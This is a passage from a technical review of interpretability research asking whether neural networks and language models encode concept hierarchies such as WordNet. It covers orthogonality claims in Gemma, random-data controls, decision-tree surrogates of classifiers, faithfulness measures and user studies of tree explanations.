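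This can make comparisons between networks misleading. A network trained on both an easy and a hard question looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy one, and very different from those trained on only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard questions resembled networks trained on easy ones more than they resembled each other. A low match with a taxonomy is therefore also weak evidence that a network lacks the taxonomy's categories.

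A near-perfect match between two representations can be informative about what a network is able to do. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that as the similarity of two representations approached its maximum of 1, the chance that they supported nearly equal accuracy also approached 1. Representations with low similarity often supported equal accuracy too. But correlations between networks and WordNet are far from perfect, and equal accuracy doesn't establish that two networks reach their answers by the same steps.

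*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows more exactly when similarities between representations reflect the function a network computes in deep linear networks, the kind that Saxe and colleagues studied. If the weights have enough freedom, these similarities can drift unpredictably while the network keeps computing the same function. They track the function reliably only if some constraint, such as keeping the weights as small as possible, allows only one pattern of similarities. Even then, different constraints can give different patterns for the same function.

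Lampinen and colleagues still want to study representations. They acknowledge that the differences between easy and hard features correspond to real differences in computation, so "bias" may not be quite the right word. But they count a pattern of activity as a representation only if changing it changes the system's behaviour as expected. Comparing a classifier's confusions or weights with WordNet tests only whether the categories can be read from the network.

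## Hierarchies in the geometry of language models, and tests against random data

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) predicted that a language model's vector for a category should be at right angles to the differences between its members' vectors. They reported this pattern for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma 2B. Critics then got the same pattern from nonsense categories and from random numbers.

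### What a vector for "animal" has to do

A language model scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) much as an image classifier scores labels, by multiplying its last internal state, *h*, by that token's output vector. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens, and each output vector contains 2,048 numbers. Park and colleagues studied only the output vectors.

They treat a concept as a list of tokens. The list for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept sits below another if all its tokens are also on the other's list, so "mammal" sits below "animal".

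Adding the vector for "animal" to *h* should make animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. Suppose the scores are 5 for "dog", 4 for "eagle" and 6 for "car", and adding the vector raises both animal scores by 2 and leaves "car" unchanged. The scores become 7, 6 and 6, so the highest-scoring word changes from "car" to "dog", but "dog" still scores 1 more than "eagle". If the vector had raised "dog" by more than "eagle", it would partly be a vector for "mammal".

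Adding a vector raises a word's score by the inner product of that vector and the word's output vector. An ideal animal vector therefore has the same inner product with every animal word, and a different one shared by all other words. Park and colleagues set this second value to zero by their choice of origin.

The right angles follow from this. In a two-dimensional example, the animal vector could be (3, 0), the mammal vector (3, 2) and the bird vector (3, −2). Mammal and bird have the same first coordinate because mammals and birds are equally animals. Their difference is (0, 4), and its dot product with the animal vector is 3 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0, so the two are perpendicular, or orthogonal. The step from animal to mammal, (0, 2), is also perpendicular to the animal vector.

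The usual measure of the angle between two vectors is its cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 5/13, or about 0.38, because they share the animal part. So the theory predicts that a category is perpendicular to the differences within it, but that sibling categories such as mammal and bird are somewhat similar.

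All this holds only if such vectors exist, and whether Gemma has them is a question for experiment.

### Whitening

Angles, like the distances used to build an induced hierarchy, depend on the scale of each coordinate, which the model's behaviour doesn't determine. If we stretch the output vectors in some direction and shrink *h* by the same factor in that direction, the probabilities stay the same.

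Park and colleagues settled the matter with a principle from their earlier work. Concepts that can vary freely, such as the sex of the person described and the language of the text, should be perpendicular. To approximate a scale with this property, they whitened the output vectors:

*g*(*y*) = Σ^(−1/2) (*γ*(*y*) − *μ*)

Here *γ*(*y*) is the original vector for the word *y*, *μ* is the average vector over the whole vocabulary, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The formula shifts the vectors so that their average is zero, then rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions.

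The choice to whiten matters a great deal, because the predicted cosines were not close to zero without it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some independent support for whitening, as it found no meaningful features in a model's output vectors without it. But *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), which compared directions in the vectors with people's ratings of words, tried the same whitening and concluded that mild departures from right angles in the original vectors reflect meaning rather than noise. If so, whitening may remove some of the meaningful structure it is supposed to reveal.

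### The 957 concepts

For each concept, Park and colleagues looked for the direction along which its words lie far from zero but close to one another. This is a variant of a standard method called linear discriminant analysis:

direction = Cov(*g*)⁻¹ × mean(*g*)

The method computes both the mean and the covariance from the concept's own words, and sets the vector's length to the words' average position along that direction. A few dozen words can't determine a covariance in 2,048 dimensions, so the method pulls its estimate towards an equal spread in every direction. This makes the vector similar to the plain average of the concept's words, which is easier to reason about.

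Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet. In Gemma's vocabulary, 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts had at least 50 words, including plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. In the first version of the study, from June 2024, they reported, without a shuffled control, that parent and child concepts had similar vectors and that the step from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the step from grandparent to parent.

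They also plotted categories such as mammal, bird and fish, and found that their vectors formed a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and the equivalent shape in higher dimensions for more. The words in each category clustered around that category's corner.

### Why random data gives the same picture

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues showed that random concepts have the same geometry, and that even opposites appear to be orthogonal. They reran the original code on nonsense categories, one of which began with toaster, penguin and jelly, and on lists of emotion words, where joy appeared orthogonal to sadness. The animal plots also looked much the same when they replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones. In the abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional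 spaces".

Their argument starts from the fact that the cosine of two random vectors in *n* dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/*n* (*Epistemology of Generative AI*, 2026). Its typical size is therefore 1/√*n*.

| Dimensions | Typical size of the cosine | Typical departure from a right angle | Pairs with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 35° | 10% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 18° | 23% |
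| 100 | 0.10 | 6° | 68% |
| 768 | 0.04 | 2° | 99% |
| 2,048 | 0.02 | 1° | over 99.999% |

In three dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the angle is almost certain to be within a few degrees of a right angle.

Whitening pushes a trained model's vectors towards the typical angle between random vectors, even though they aren't random. If there were no more words than dimensions, whitening could make practically every pair perpendicular, regardless of what the model had learned. Gemma has about 125 times as many words as dimensions, so whitening can't do that, but it still fixes the average squared dot product. After whitening, the squared length of a word's vector averages 2,048, and so does the squared dot product over all pairs of words. A typical dot product is then √2,048, or about 45.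 If the words have similar lengths, dividing by 2,048 gives a typical cosine of 0.02, the same as for random vectors.

But whitening fixes only this average. "Dog" and "cats" can still be much closer than "dog" and "sandwich", so the vectors can contain information about meaning. The question is whether the tests Park and colleagues ran would detect this information.

A parent concept's vector can be at right angles to the step from parent to child even when the words in their lists are unrelated. In an example from the published version of Park and colleagues' study, the child's list is dog, sandwich and running, and the parent's list adds France, scientist and diamond. If all six word vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then the dot product of child and parent is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/6. The dot product of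 the parent with itself is 6 × 1/6 × 1/6, also 1/6. The dot product of the parent with the step from parent to child is therefore 1/6 − 1/6 = 0, which means they are at right angles. This result comes entirely from the parent's list including the child's.

The theorem defines a concept as a list, so it applies to the list "dog, sandwich, running" as well as to mammals. Nonsense categories with right angles are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they show that right angles aren't evidence of a hierarchy of meaning.

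The same example explains why nonsense categories look so tidy in the plots. The product of "dog" with the child's vector is 1/3, which is also the squared length of that vector, so "dog" lies exactly at its tip. So do "sandwich" and "running", while "France" lies at zero. Any list of perpendicular words will appear to share a perfect common feature if one plots the words used to fit the vector, as Park and colleagues did in their animal plots.

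Simplices are just as easy to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie on one plane. These exceptions practically never occur with random points in 2,048 dimensions.

### The reply and the new controls

Park agreed with the critics that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines", but disputed the result for emotions because the critics' plot had not used a vector for joy. Estimating the vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' own word lists gave a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the typical random value. This fits the theory's prediction that the vectors for sibling concepts share a part, in this case "emotion".

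Park also reported a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy, to show that these two are not perpendicular. This number is less informative, since the cosine would be 0.71 if the vectors for sadness and joy were perpendicular and equal in length. There is no strong reason to expect opposites to point in opposite directions, as the critics had, because a phrase such as "She was overcome with" makes both "joy" and "sadness" more likely.

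The published version added several controls. The table compares the main ones with those of the critics.

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense categories (Golechha and colleagues) | Gemma's vectors | which words belong together |
| Random output vectors (Golechha and colleagues) | the categories | the vectors themselves |
| Shuffled output vectors (Park and colleagues) | the set of vectors and the overlaps between lists | which word has which vector |
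| Random parent (Park and colleagues) | the vectors and the concepts | which concept counts as the parent |

As Park pointed out in the reply, shuffling the vectors amounts to using nonsense categories that overlap in the same pattern as WordNet's. The two sides therefore ran nearly the same test, and their results agreed where they measured the same thing. With all the words included, parents were as perpendicular to the steps below them in the shuffled data as in the real data.

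But the real vectors did better in other comparisons by Park and colleagues. In one, they fitted each concept's vector to 70% of its words and checked where the other 30% fell on a scale from 0 (no membership) to 1 (full membership). In another, they drew a separate 70% sample for each concept, so a parent's sample no longer had to include its child's.

| Test | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
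| Position of words left out of the fit | near 1 | near 0 |
| Sibling concepts, such as mammal and bird | similar | nearly perpendicular |
| Parent against the step to its child, all words | perpendicular | perpendicular |
| Parent against the step to its child, separate samples | perpendicular | cosine around −0.2 |

### What exceeds the random level

The clearest evidence is that a vector fitted to some mammal words also picks out mammal words left out of the fit, which a vector fitted to unrelated words could not do. The output vectors of words in the same WordNet category therefore have something in common. The similarity between siblings also disappears after shuffling, so it isn't a product of high dimensions or of the method.

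The result with separate samples is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues take it as evidence that the right angles reflect meaning, since a cosine of −0.2 is far from zero in so many dimensions. But unrelated words should give roughly the same value. If all the word vectors are perpendicular and a child has half its parent's words, the expected cosine is about −0.24, because the parent's vector is only an average of the words drawn for it and the child's sample misses some of them. Real mammal words don't have this problem, because they share an animal part with all the animal words, including those drawn only for the parent. So this test does detect meaning, but only the same shared part that showed up in the words left out of the fit, and it adds little evidence for right angles as such.

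The random parent is a weaker control, because high dimensions alone could produce the same result. Park and colleagues found that the cosine was far from zero when the parent was a randomly chosen concept, and concluded that high dimensions alone don't explain the right angles. But unrelated vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, and if a child and an unrelated "parent" are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the step to the child is −0.71. A true parent avoids this because its vector overlaps with the child's. The parent's vector in the nonsense example also overlaps with the child's, but only because the two concepts share words.

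Golechha and colleagues were therefore right that the simplices and the original right angles are not evidence of a hierarchy of meaning. But "trivially true" is too strong for the study as a whole, because the similarities among words of the same category are well above the random level. These similarities also appeared for verbs and in Meta's larger LLaMA-3-8B. When Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) presented the study at a conference in April 2025, they still described hierarchy as encoded in right angles, although they now showed the shuffled similarities beside the real ones.

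The remaining evidence is a match in similarity in the last layer only, and Nava and Wyart found that word statistics could produce it. Park and colleagues reported that adding the difference between two parent concepts, such as animal and plant, shifted those words' relative scores by 5 to 14 while hardly changing the balance between two child concepts. But in the last layer, that shift is just the product of two vectors and is the same for every text. The result confirms the angles but doesn't show that earlier layers use them.

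### Choosing what to scramble

A hierarchy score means little without a scrambled hierarchy's score for comparison. Nonsense lists give the same cosine of zero as hundreds of WordNet concepts, so that result is weak evidence for the theory. The score on words left out of the fit is more informative, because it is 1 for the real concepts and 0 for the nonsense lists.

One kind of shuffling may not be enough, because each kind tests a different claim. Park and colleagues shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary, which replaces a group of related words with unrelated ones. The real data could then score higher simply because animal words resemble one another, even if WordNet had arranged them badly. Nava and Wyart used a stricter shuffle that keeps the same words in each tree and only swaps their positions. If swapping words such as "bird" and "daisy" doesn't change the score, the score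 doesn't depend on the tree's branches.

The real arrangement did better than this shuffle in their fifteen-word trees. In seven-word trees, which let them use 144 different root words instead of 21, it still did better for most roots. This is better evidence for WordNet's branches than Park and colleagues' shuffle, because the general resemblance between the words is the same in the real and shuffled trees.

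Shuffling within levels can rule out another simple explanation. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the middle layers of four language models, where Park and colleagues' method doesn't work. They also included names of more than one token, such as Babe Ruth. Given a phrase like "Tokyo is part of", their method learns a linear map from the model's state at "Tokyo" to its later state at "Japan", with a separate map for each level of each hierarchy. It then uses the map in reverse to find a direction for each parent, and predicts the parent whose direction best fits the child.

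Sakata and colleagues tested places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They held out whole branches so that the method couldn't succeed by memorising a branch. For places, they learned the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The method found the right parent 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. When they shuffled the correct answers among parents at the same level of the same hierarchy, accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 1.8%. Because the shuffled answers were still at the right level, this drop shows that the method was doing more than telling levels apart, such as cities from countries.

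The individual errors suggest that these accurate steps don't always form a path through a tree. For the Chinese city of Leping, the predicted chain in Llama 3.1 8B ran through India to Eastern Asia. For the dolphin, it ran correctly to Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but then to fish. Because each level has its own map, the method can get an upper level right after getting a lower one wrong, which a decision tree that starts at the top could not do.

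This control is also limited because Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps to the correct hierarchy and shuffled only the answers used for scoring. Any method that is usually right will score about as well as guessing under such a test, so the control establishes what guessing would score, but not how easily the method could fit a false hierarchy. Testing that would require fitting the maps to scrambled parents as well and measuring how often the method recovers them.

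## Replacing the classifier's decision with a tree

Another way to test a concept hierarchy is to run it as a classifier and check whether it gives the same answers as the network. The idea goes back to the 1990s. A survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2022) describes TREPAN, an early method that labels examples with a network's answers and grows a decision tree to reproduce them. Its measure of success was fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agree.

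Li and colleagues think that typical decision trees can't do the same for modern deep networks, because a single tree isn't expressive enough. Many later methods keep most of the network and turn only its last step into a tree. Wan and colleagues' neural-backed decision trees work this way, and several 2026 studies still build on them.

### From class scores to a path

Wan and colleagues start from the induced hierarchy of a trained classifier's last layer, with node names from WordNet. They give each inner node a weight vector, which is the average of the weight vectors of the classes below it. To classify an image, the program starts at the root and takes the dot product of each branch's vector with *h*, the last layer's input. It follows the branch with the larger result and repeats this until it reaches a single class.

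Multiplying *h* by the average of two vectors gives the same result as multiplying it by each vector and averaging the products. For a node above cat and dog,

score(node) = ½ (*w*cat + *w*dog) · *h* = ½ (score(cat) + score(dog))

An inner node's score is therefore the average of the class scores below it. Wan and colleagues' program uses this to compute the whole path from the finished class scores. So the network has already scored every class before the tree makes its first decision, and the tree uses nothing else from inside the network.

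Suppose a picture of a cat gets scores of 5 for cat, 0 for dog, 3.5 for bird and 2.5 for plane, and the induced hierarchy groups cat with dog and bird with plane. The ordinary classifier picks cat because it has the highest score. At the root of the tree, cat and dog average 2.5, while bird and plane average 3, so the program takes the second branch and then picks bird, which scores higher than plane.

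Wan and colleagues call this hard inference. Their preferred method, soft inference, uses softmax to turn the scores at each fork into probabilities, multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class, and picks the class with the largest product. Here the root gives 38% to the cat-dog branch and 62% to the bird-plane branch. Cat gets 99% of the first and bird gets 73% of the second, so bird still has the largest product, about 45% to cat's 38%.

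| Class | Score | Classifier's probability | Tree's probability (soft inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Dog | 0 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Bird | 3.5 | 17.0% | 45.5% |
| Plane | 2.5 | 6.3% | 16.7% |

Soft inference does correct some mistakes. If bird had scored 3 and plane 2.8, the root would still have favoured their branch, and hard inference would still have ended at bird. But the split between bird and plane would have been nearly even, so soft inference would have given cat 40%, bird 33% and plane 27%, and chosen cat.

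The tree fails on the original picture because the picture looks so little like a dog, and dog's low score lowers the average for the whole "animal" branch. If dog's score rises from 0 to 2, the tree's probability for cat goes up from 38% to 59%, while the classifier's goes down from 76% to 74%. In the tree, evidence for dog is also evidence for "animal", so it can raise cat's probability, whereas in the ordinary classifier a higher score for dog always lowers it.

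A neural-backed tree, unlike a tree that passes the highest class score up to each node, can give different answers from the network, so it matters how often it does.

### Training the network to fit the tree

Wan and colleagues ran their trees on a ResNet-18 classifier, first without further training and then after training the network to suit the tree. The table shows accuracy with soft inference.

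| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary classifier | Tree without retraining | Tree after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% |

Without retraining, the tree did almost as well as the classifier on ten classes but fell far behind on 100 and 200. Hard inference was even less accurate, at 57.63% on CIFAR-100 and 39.57% on TinyImageNet. Given the gaps in accuracy, the tree and the classifier must have given different answers on at least 14% of the CIFAR-100 pictures and 19% of the TinyImageNet pictures. So for a network trained in the usual way, an induced hierarchy run like this doesn't even match the outputs well.

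The retraining adds a second penalty to the usual one. Classifiers normally learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Wan and colleagues also apply this penalty to the tree's probability:

loss = *β* × (−ln *p*classifier) + *ω* × (−ln *p*tree)

For the cat picture, the first penalty is −ln 0.762 = 0.27 and the second is −ln 0.375 = 0.98. The weight *ω* starts at zero and grows during training, while *β* shrinks, because a tree over the classes doesn't help while the weights are still meaningless. Wan and colleagues also tried hierarchical softmax, a more traditional loss that penalises each fork separately instead of the path as a whole, but it reached only 74.09% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

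The two penalties can conflict. On the cat picture, the ordinary penalty lowers dog's score, but the tree penalty raises it, because a higher score for dog makes the tree more likely to take the correct branch. Retraining therefore makes a different network, whose class scores have to move together in the groups that the tree specifies, rather than uncovering a hierarchy that the original network was already using. Where they could, Wan and colleagues trained this second network from scratch, so they used a tree derived from one network to explain another.

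The tree might still describe the second network's computation, but the accuracy figures can't establish this. Retraining doesn't change the last layer's design, so the same weights can run either as a tree or as an ordinary classifier. The retrained ResNet-18 got almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-100 both ways, 77.09% as a tree and 76.96% as an ordinary classifier.

Wan and colleagues offer more direct evidence that retraining gives the inner nodes general meanings. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes and tested it on pictures from TinyImageNet classes it had never seen, such as turtles. The retrained tree's animal-vehicle node sent 74.79% of the pictures to the correct side. An ordinary ResNet-18's final label was on the correct side for 66.08%. The gap was larger when separating carnivores from hoofed mammals, at 67.78% against 51.37%.

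However, this comparison changes both the training and how the broad group is chosen. A node averages over many classes, whereas the ordinary network had to pick one. On some tests, the ordinary network could also pick a class outside both groups, which the node could not. This probably explains why the ordinary network scored only 45.50% on one of the two-way choices, below the 50% expected by chance. Using averages for the ordinary network as well would have isolated the effect of training.

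The names of the nodes are also less reliable than they look. To test the name "vehicle", Wan and colleagues passed unseen kinds of vehicle through the node and counted how many took the correct branch. For animals and vehicles, 80% to 95% did. But when they tried pictures of seashores with no objects in them, 88% went to a group of vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly ending at "ship". A test that uses only animals and vehicles can't distinguish a node for vehicles from one that partly responds to water.

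### Which tree the network can learn

With retraining, the induced hierarchy reached 77.09% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a WordNet tree reached 74.08%. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 64.23% and 60.26%. Wan and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to WordNet's focus on meaning instead of appearance. But the comparison measures how well a network can learn to work with each tree, so respectable accuracy after training is weak evidence that the tree already described the network well. Even the WordNet tree came within two points of the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-100.

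Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, tested an even less suitable tree, one that grouped classes at random. They kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained the tree on top of it, with each node weighing a short list of written concepts such as "whisker pads". On CIFAR-100, the random tree scored 69.97%, compared with 71.13% for a tree built by Wan and colleagues' method and 72.16% for one built from averages of CLIP's image features. The grouping mattered much more on TinyImageNet, where the random tree was more than ten points behind.

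When Wang and Paschke replaced the written concepts with random dictionary phrases, the tree still classified 76.46% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 91.59% with relevant concepts. The phrases' positions in CLIP's space carry information about pictures even if their meanings are unrelated to the task. Relevant concepts can also mislead. One explanation for a picture of a belted kingfisher listed "orange streaks", which the bird in the picture didn't have.

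Despite these problems, researchers treat the clustering itself as informative about meaning. *HCL-FF* (2026) uses Wan and colleagues' procedure to get class hierarchies for training another kind of network, and describes them as reflecting the semantic relationships that the classifier encodes. But the procedure doesn't always give a sensible tree. Wan and colleagues found that a ResNet-10 with 93.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 produced one that grouped airplane with cat and frog. They suggest that more accurate networks have more sensible weights, since a network with 97.62% accuracy separated all the animals from the vehicles. That is only one comparison, and the ResNet-10 classified most images correctly even though its tree wasn't sensible.

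### Trees inside vision-language models

Schwalbe and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 13 vision-language models, which represent pictures and text as points in one shared space. These models can classify a picture without being trained on the classes in question (zero-shot classification), by finding the class whose point is closest in direction to the picture's point.

Schwalbe and colleagues built their trees from each class's average point, representing the classes by pictures, written descriptions or both. Each inner node is the average of its children. To classify a picture, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the closest child. The table gives averages over all models and all three ways of representing the classes.

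| Dataset | Classes | Direct accuracy | Tree accuracy | Faithfulness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.6% | 82% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 63% | 35% | 55% |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 49% | 22% | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 67.5% | 18% | 26% |

The tree resembled direct classification less as the number of classes grew, partly because a larger tree has more forks where the program can go wrong. The longest path had about 6 forks for CIFAR-10 and 51 for ImageNet, on average. If the program chose correctly at each fork 97% of the time, it would reach the right class 83% of the time after 6 forks but only 21% after 51.

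Schwalbe and colleagues found that stopping early helped a little. When no child was close enough to the picture, their program returned the parent, such as "vehicle", instead of choosing a child. On the three larger datasets, this brought the answer closer to the last correct node on the path. It didn't bring the answer closer to the correct class in SUMO, a general human-made ontology (a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations).

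A high faithfulness ratio, which is the tree's accuracy divided by the direct accuracy, is only weak evidence for a tree because it doesn't show how often the tree and the model agree. With the average CIFAR-10 accuracies, they could give the same answer on as many as 95% of pictures or as few as 69%, depending on whether they make their mistakes on the same ones. A low ratio is good evidence against a tree. With the ImageNet accuracies of 18% and 67.5%, for example, the tree and the model can't agree on more than about half the pictures.

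Better measures compare the two sets of outputs directly, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes as a common strategy. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) averages the squared difference between the two models' probabilities over a stated set of inputs. For the cat picture in the worked example, the two probabilities for cat are 0.762 and 0.375, so the squared difference is about 0.15. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues for measuring the error over all the classes, not just the predicted one.

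### A count picture by picture

*MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts that a ratio leaves out. The study tested GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and a small Llama model, all older vision-language models. A language model wrote a tree of questions for each dataset, and a person corrected it. At each node, the vision-language model received the picture and one question, and its answer determined the next question. For comparison, each model also chose directly from the full list of classes. The table pools the results from all three models.

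| Dataset | Both right | Only the direct answer right | Only the tree right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,333 | 689 | 157 | 821 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 864 | 535 | 177 | 1,127 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 673 | 1,779 | 43 | 505 |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 677 | 780 | 88 | 1,005 |

On CIFAR-10, the tree was right 1,490 times and the direct answer 2,022 times, a ratio of 74%. The accuracy gap is 18 percentage points, but their answers differed in at least 28% of cases, because the tree was sometimes right where the direct answer was wrong. The actual rate of disagreement is probably higher, since two wrong answers can also differ.

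Direct answers were more accurate than the tree for every model on every dataset. To find out why, Mesabah and colleagues asked the tree's questions in two ways. GPT-4o answered 80% of the questions about digits correctly when told the digit but shown no picture, and 63% when shown only the picture. Yet it named the digit in a picture correctly 91.5% of the time.

GPT-4o often gets the digit right when it can't answer these questions, so it probably doesn't use them to recognise digits. It evidently associates the digit's name with many of the features in the tree, so it could give a convincing explanation after naming the digit. This evidence is limited because a model's written answers may leave out information that its internal states contain. Some of the failures also came from the scoring program, which couldn't interpret 11% to 22% of the paths, depending on the dataset. However, a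 less strict program recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

Mesabah and colleagues don't conclude that hierarchies are useless for classification. Their trees couldn't correct a mistake made at an earlier branch, and shallower trees or better questions might work better.

### Faithfulness and agreement with human ontologies

Schwalbe and colleagues also compared their trees with three human-made ontologies. For each branch, they checked whether the lower node's concept falls beneath the upper node's in the ontology, preferably within a step or two. The resulting consistency score fell as the faithfulness ratio rose, with correlations of −0.63 for SUMO, −0.61 for Yago and −0.18 for OpenCyc. They interpret this as a trade-off between separating the classes well and arranging them as people would.

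If that is right, choosing the tree that looks most sensible would tend to give a worse description of the model. But the correlations pool four datasets that differ greatly in size and subject. CIFAR-10 had the highest faithfulness and low consistency, about 0.8 for SUMO. The bird dataset had low faithfulness and a consistency of about 0.97, perhaps because any grouping of birds is easy to fit under "bird". Differences between the datasets could therefore produce a negative correlation even if no single dataset had a trade-off.

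The results for CIFAR-10 alone show no clear trade-off, since trees built from written descriptions had both the lowest average faithfulness and the lowest consistency with SUMO. The correlation over all the experiments also depends on the choice of score, and was positive, at 0.51, with an alternative measure of agreement with Yago. The evidence for a general trade-off is therefore mixed, though it does not support the opposite assumption, that a sensible-looking tree is more likely to be faithful.

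A firmer finding is that one model can yield very different trees. Schwalbe and colleagues compared the trees built from a model's pictures and from its text by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages for the 13 models lay between 0.56 and 0.65, while two random trees with 1,000 classes score about 0.54. The picture trees were also much more faithful on average, with a ratio of 63% against 39% for the text trees. Anyone presenting "the model's hierarchy" therefore has to say which tree they mean and why.

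### The same answers by different steps

Even a tree that agreed with a network on every possible picture would match it only in outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an example where the steps differ. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that a program can convert any such forest into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. The forest runs all its trees and counts the votes, whereas the single tree reaches the same answer by following one path that the forest never takes.

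In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured each model's confidence in "yes" and how much it changed when they deleted a sentence from the prompt. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but its changes after deletions accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's changes. So models often agreed on the answer while depending on different sentences.

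Part of that gap arose because two models that both answer a question correctly will agree for that reason alone. Chlenski and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when they took the correct answer into account, and reversed for questions that both models got right. Deleting part of the input is still a stricter test than comparing answers, and it can reveal flaws in a surrogate tree that scores well on fidelity. When dog scores 2 in the worked case, the tree and the classifier both pick cat. If dog's score then falls, the classifier becomes more confident in cat and the tree becomes less confident.

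A model that closely imitates a network can also miss what makes the network good at its task. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs, with an agreement score of 0.92, but it predicted the real costs less accurately than the network did.

Some explanations can't contradict the network's prediction. In *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, Yang and Wang (2024) have a language model write a tree of visual attributes for each class, such as a dog's wet nose or floppy ears. They collect pictures of each attribute, remove attributes that few of the network's training pictures match, and add detail to those that many match. For a new picture, the network first predicts the class. The program then finds the attributes in its trees that are closest to the picture's features and presents the paths to them as the reasons for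 the prediction.

Yang and Wang do use the network's own features, so the path may reveal which attributes the picture shares with others that the network represents similarly. But the prediction is already final when the program starts looking for a path, so the path can't change the answer, and comparing answers can't show that the path is wrong. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) has a related limitation. It describes a picture by searching a WordNet-style hierarchy for a path that starts at the root. Since the search is designed to return such a path, getting one isn't evidence that the model's own representation is organised as a tree.

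### What people make of the trees

Wan and colleagues also ran surveys comparing the trees with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer. In the first survey, participants saw three pictures, one of which the model had misclassified. They had to identify it from the explanations, without seeing the model's final answers. A tree explanation listed the groups along the path with their probabilities, for example "Animal (90%)" and then "Mammal (95%)".

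Participants found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the trees and in 87 with saliency maps. Random guessing would find about 200, so the trees helped people do somewhat better than guessing. Much of the nearly threefold improvement that Wan and colleagues report came from how badly people did with saliency maps. Wan and colleagues point out that the maps usually highlight the main object whether the answer is right or wrong. That would explain a result near 200, but not one as low as 87, so the maps seem to have misled people.

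The task limited how well anyone could do with the trees, because about 37% of the tree's mistakes happened at the last fork, which participants didn't see. If they had caught every visible mistake and guessed at the rest, they would have found about 450.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation can help people without being faithful. If a model labels a picture of a frog as a truck, a program could look up "truck" in WordNet and print a path that begins with "vehicle" without examining the network, and people would spot the mistake just as easily.

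A second survey used pictures so blurred that people working alone identified only 27.2% of them. Participants then saw two suggested answers, one from the tree model with its path and one from an ordinary network with a saliency map. The two models always disagreed. Each was right in 30% of cases, and both were wrong in the other 40%. Of 600 responses, 312 (52%) followed the tree model and 167 (28%) followed the ordinary network.

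Wan and colleagues present this as an improvement in trust, but participants had no more reason to trust the tree model than its rival. If the tree model was right in 30% of the 600 responses, at most 180 of the 312 responses that followed it can have been correct, so at least 132 (42%) were wrong. The suggestions still helped overall, raising accuracy to 42.5%, which is higher than always following either model would have achieved. Participants must therefore have used some judgement about which suggestion to accept, although the survey can't separate the effect of the path from that of the suggested label.

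In a third survey, the two models gave the same answer and participants chose which explanation came from the more trustworthy expert. Of the 374 who preferred one, 65.9% chose the tree. When the shared answer was wrong, the figure was 73.5%. Participants evidently found the trees more persuasive than saliency maps, even when the trees supported a mistake. The survey measured how plausible the explanations seemed and did not test whether they were faithful to the models' computation.

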